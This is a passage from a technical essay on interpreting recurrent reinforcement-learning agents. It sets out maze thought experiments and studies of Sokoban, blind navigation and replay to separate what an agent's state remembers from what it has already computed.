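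The view should be repeated only after the light is off. Otherwise each repetition shows the colour again, and an improvement could come from a firmer memory of it. A stronger design combines the first two tests. The agent sees a red or a blue light, and then gets either no thinking steps or five. In all four cases, it ends up at the start of the same maze with the light off. The current view is the same each time, so any difference in behaviour or in a probe's readings has come through the state.

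The first three turns should become clearer with time, whatever the colour. The colour should be readable at once and become no clearer with time. The fourth turn should depend on the colour, but only after the network has had time to combine the colour with the map. If we compared only different colours, we would mistake the fourth turn for a memory, because it varies with the light. If we compared only different waiting times, we would mistake it for a computation, because it needs time.

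### Moving a state into another episode

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied an agent that needs memory. It has to reach a given point in a simulated copy of a real house that it has never visited. It has no vision or sense of touch, and receives only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. Its recurrent core is an ordinary LSTM. It reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, but its paths were far from the shortest.

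Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agent's memory goes by rebuilding its state from an empty start using only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000, and an agent covers 89 metres on average in that many steps. The failure at $k = 1$ is clear evidence that the agent relies on remembered observations, because no amount of computation could locate the walls of an unfamiliar house from a pair of coordinates.

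The figure of 1,000 steps is harder to interpret, because a budget of $k$ observations also limits the network to $k$ updates. Some of the gain from a larger budget could come from more updates to process recent facts. Short histories are also unusual for an agent trained on long ones. Wijmans and colleagues partly dealt with this by training agents at fixed budgets, but even at 256, the largest budget they managed, the agent did not match the unlimited one. Showing the network the last observation several more times at a small $k$ would help separate the two limits, since it adds updates without adding facts.

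Wijmans and colleagues then let one agent walk from a start to a target and moved its final state into a second blind agent with the same task. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant. It also did better on the way back from the target to the start, and it took shortcuts that left out the first agent's detours. A recording of the first agent's moves would have reproduced the detours and been little use in reverse. The state seems to hold something closer to a map, and the researchers could decode the layout of the free floor space from it.

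That map depends on both memory and computation. The first agent may have dropped the detours from its stored route as it walked, or the second agent may have found the shortcuts in what it received. Both agents worked in the same house with the same pair of endpoints, so we can't tell from the transplant which happened.

Moving a state between two different mazes would be more revealing. An experimenter could copy the state from just after a red light in one maze into an agent at the start of another, where the route to the red exit has different turns. If the state holds the colour, the agent should end up at the red exit. If it holds turns, the agent should start out on the first maze's route. It might then correct the turns, since it can see the new map, as the Sokoban network often does after an edit to its plan. It couldn't correct a wrong colour, because nothing on the map would show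 that it was wrong. An edit that lasts even though it lowers the agent's reward is therefore a sign of a remembered observation.

### Changing the world after a plan has formed

Bush and colleagues changed ten handmade Sokoban levels while their agent was playing. In five of them, they added a wall across the agent's planned route for a box, and the decoded plan switched to another route every time. In the other five, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the shorter route in three of these levels and stayed the same in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

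In the two cases where the plan stayed the same, a wall had been removed and the old route still worked, so nothing on the board conflicted with the plan, whereas a new wall conflicts with the arrows on its square. If the network recomputed its plan at every timestep, it should usually have found the shorter route, as it does on other boards. The unchanged plans therefore look like stored computation that has gone out of date. One could confirm this by starting an episode with the wall already missing and checking whether the agent takes the shorter route.

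It is less clear that the network handles added and removed walls differently, because the timing also differed. All five added walls appeared after the first timestep. Two of the removed walls also disappeared then, and the plan changed in both levels. Two others disappeared after the second timestep, and the plan changed in one of those levels. Another disappeared after the third, and the plan did not change. A plan may be harder to change once it has settled. Bush and colleagues also show the decoded plans only for the first six timesteps, so the network had less time to react to the later changes.

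In the maze, an agent that remembers the colour and one that stores only the resulting turn will both play perfectly if the map stays the same. Swapping the two exits on the map just before the fourth junction can tell them apart. The first agent can still use the colour to find the correct exit. The second, which worked out "left" from the old map and discarded the colour, will take the wrong turn even with more time to think.

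Plans constantly go out of date in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze as it collects food. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) network on the game and found little evidence of the arrows they had seen in Sokoban, which cover the rest of the episode. When they limited the probes to the next 16 timesteps, they could decode which squares the agent would visit. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. A shorter horizon makes sense when a ghost can spoil a plan at any moment. But they chose the 16-timestep label after trying the rest-of-episode one, describe the results as very preliminary, and report no interventions, so it isn't clear that the agent uses these paths.

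### An agent that must remember a goal and compute a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained an agent on a task much like the invented maze. The agent searches a 4×4 grid for a reward. It can see the walls, but it can't see the reward until it reaches it. Each time it finds the reward, it is moved to a random square and has to find its way back. Its old route is then useless, but its memory of the reward's location is as valuable as before.

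At each step of a 20-second episode, the agent can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or simulate up to eight of its own moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. It simulates them using a model of the maze that it learned in training. The simulated moves, and whether they reached the goal, then go back into the network as an extra input and change its hidden state.

Jensen and colleagues point out that a simulation gives the agent no privileged information, because everything in it comes from the agent's own memory and predictions. Apart from the random choice of which moves to simulate, whatever a simulation adds to the state is therefore stored computation by design. The trained agents simulated on about 30% of iterations. They simulated more often in situations where 94 human participants took longer to think, such as when they were far from the goal. The participants thought longest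 before their first move from a new square, when they knew the goal but had no route.

This is good evidence that extra computation helps even when the agent already has all the facts it needs. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary recurrent networks organise their states, because the experimenters built in the option to simulate and trained the maze model separately from the reward, although the agent learned when to simulate. A natural next step would be to read the goal and the best next move from the hidden state before and after each simulation. The goal should be equally easy to read both times, while the best move should be easier to read after the simulation.

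Neuroscientists face a related question about replay, in which brain cells that were active along a path become active again in sequence. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* contrasts an "episodic" view, in which replays are stored experiences, with an "algorithmic" view, in which they are the results of computation. Its model predicts that backward replays will take more direct paths than the matching forward ones, whereas a recording played in reverse would follow the same path.

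Replay may well serve both planning and memory. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After they had learned the outcome and had no decision ahead, they replayed more strongly the paths they had visited less often recently. People replayed paths in both cases, so the content alone couldn't show which purpose the replay served.

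### Training agents without a carried state

An agent that trains with its state reset at every timestep can learn to do without stored computation, but not without remembered observations. In the maze, let $q_n$ be the chance that $n$ layers are enough to work out the route to a given exit. Without a carried state, the agent finds the reward with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, q_n$$

More layers can raise $q_n$ to 1, but the half remains. In a task that needs both, we can measure stored computation by how much of the gap closes with more computation, and memory by how much never closes.

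Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban agents with and without a carried state. At each of three budgets, they kept computation per timestep about equal and varied how it was split between successive layers and parallel modules. At the smallest budget, agents with a carried state did best with four layers, while those without one needed eight and still did much worse. Two to four layers were enough for agents with a carried state at every budget, but agents without one were still improving at sixteen layers under the largest budget.

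This is close to the retraining comparison that the cache ablation couldn't replace, and it supports the view that a carried state reduces the number of layers needed. It doesn't show that the gap closes completely, because the agents with a carried state did better in every setting tried. The ConvLSTM's memory cell may also favour those agents, so Anokhin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler network whose two versions differ only in one connection from the previous timestep. They again found that fewer layers were enough with recurrence.

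They also used probes to compare a two-layer agent with a four-layer one. The four-layer agent's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few timesteps, and both played about equally well. They expect fewer layers to be enough only when successive timesteps belong to the same problem, for example when an agent can refine its plan while walking along a corridor. If every timestep brings a new problem that the agent has to solve at once, computation from earlier timesteps doesn't help.

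Their language experiments are harder to interpret. A recurrent transformer with two layers predicted text about as well as the best ordinary one, which had sixteen. Both could look back over 128 tokens (words or word fragments), but the recurrent state can also carry facts from earlier text, so the benefit could come from memory as well as from computation. The pattern was similar with a window of 1,024 tokens, which makes it less likely that memory of distant text explains most of the benefit.

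Some recent models repeat the same layers many times on one input before they answer. Everything such a model passes from one repetition to the next is computation on that input, so it can remember earlier inputs only if it also keeps its state between inputs. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) tried this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network of this kind that originally solved static puzzles such as Sudoku. Their agents walk through fully visible mazes in which doors open and close at random. Some agents keep their state between timesteps, and others start each timestep from the same random vector.

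Both versions reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, as expected when the agent sees the whole maze and can repeat its layers often enough to plan from scratch. In mazes with random layouts, the version with a carried state learned faster in four of five training runs, but it would do so in at least four of five about 19% of the time even if the two versions were equally fast. Its state also started each timestep closer to its final value, and further away if a door had just changed. Dang and Rawlinson take this as a sign that the agent reuses its earlier plan. That may well be right, but a changed door also changes the input, which could move the state whether or not it holds a plan. Testing whether a probe can decode the route from the carried state would give better evidence.

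In Dang and Rawlinson's agents, unlike the Sokoban networks, no training signal passes from one timestep to the next. Training therefore never rewards the network for storing something only because it will be useful later. A plan can still survive, because the network needs it for the present move and the next timestep starts from it. A colour that matters only at the fourth junction has no present use, so this training method would probably be much worse at producing remembered observations than stored computation. Dang and Rawlinson leave partly hidden environments to future work, so there is no direct test of this yet.

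In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine make a similar distinction for transformers, which can use the results of computation on earlier words when processing later ones. *Pre-caching* means computing something now because it will help later, while *breadcrumbs* are results that serve the present prediction and happen to help later as well. A transformer trained on artificial data learned to pre-cache. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained more than pre-caching did, though pre-caching became more important in larger models. If the agents in *HRM-Agent* reuse their plans, those plans are breadcrumbs. The DRC networks could have learned either, since their training signal reaches back over 20 timesteps.

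### What an explanation has to include

Saliency maps, a common way to explain a network's action, mark the parts of the current input that affect the action most. For a recurrent agent, they leave out anything that affected the action through the recurrent state. At the fourth junction, the map can mark the nearby walls but not the earlier light that determined which way to go.

Extending the method to earlier observations should identify the light. In Sokoban, though, it would also identify earlier boards, even if the current board contains the same facts, because the network worked out part of its plan when it received those boards. Strong dependence on an old observation therefore does not by itself show that the network remembers something it can no longer see.

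Counterfactual explanations become ambiguous too. Suppose we ask whether an agent would have taken a shorter route if a certain wall had been missing. We could remove the wall now and keep the agent's state, or remove it from the beginning and let the agent play up to this point again. The answers may well differ in the two levels where Bush and colleagues found that the plan didn't change. Removing the wall now tests how the agent responds to a surprise. To explain why the agent prefers long routes, we need to remove the wall from the beginning, which tests how it chooses routes.

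A feature that a probe decodes from the state need not be a remembered observation, even when it describes the past. The blind agents have no collision sensor, yet Wijmans and colleagues could decode from the state with 98% accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision. The network has to infer collisions by comparing how far the agent moved with how far that action normally takes it.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that linear decoders could read an agent's position from its recurrent state up to 50 to 100 timesteps into the past and future, and treats this as evidence of memory and planning. But if an agent usually keeps walking in the same direction, a decoder can predict its future positions from its recent ones even if the agent plans nothing. The decoder's accuracy is therefore evidence of planning only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a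 decoder given the same recent positions directly. To be evidence of *stored* planning, that advantage must also shrink when the network rebuilds its state from the current observation and the facts it needs to remember.

Finally, an explanation of the present action can leave out much of what the network is computing. Wu, Morris and Levine suggest that a model might be easier to understand if everything it computed served only its next output, but the Sokoban network also computes for later ones. Its long-term channels can hold a push that is 50 timesteps away and doesn't affect the next move, so anyone who traces only the causes of that move will miss it.
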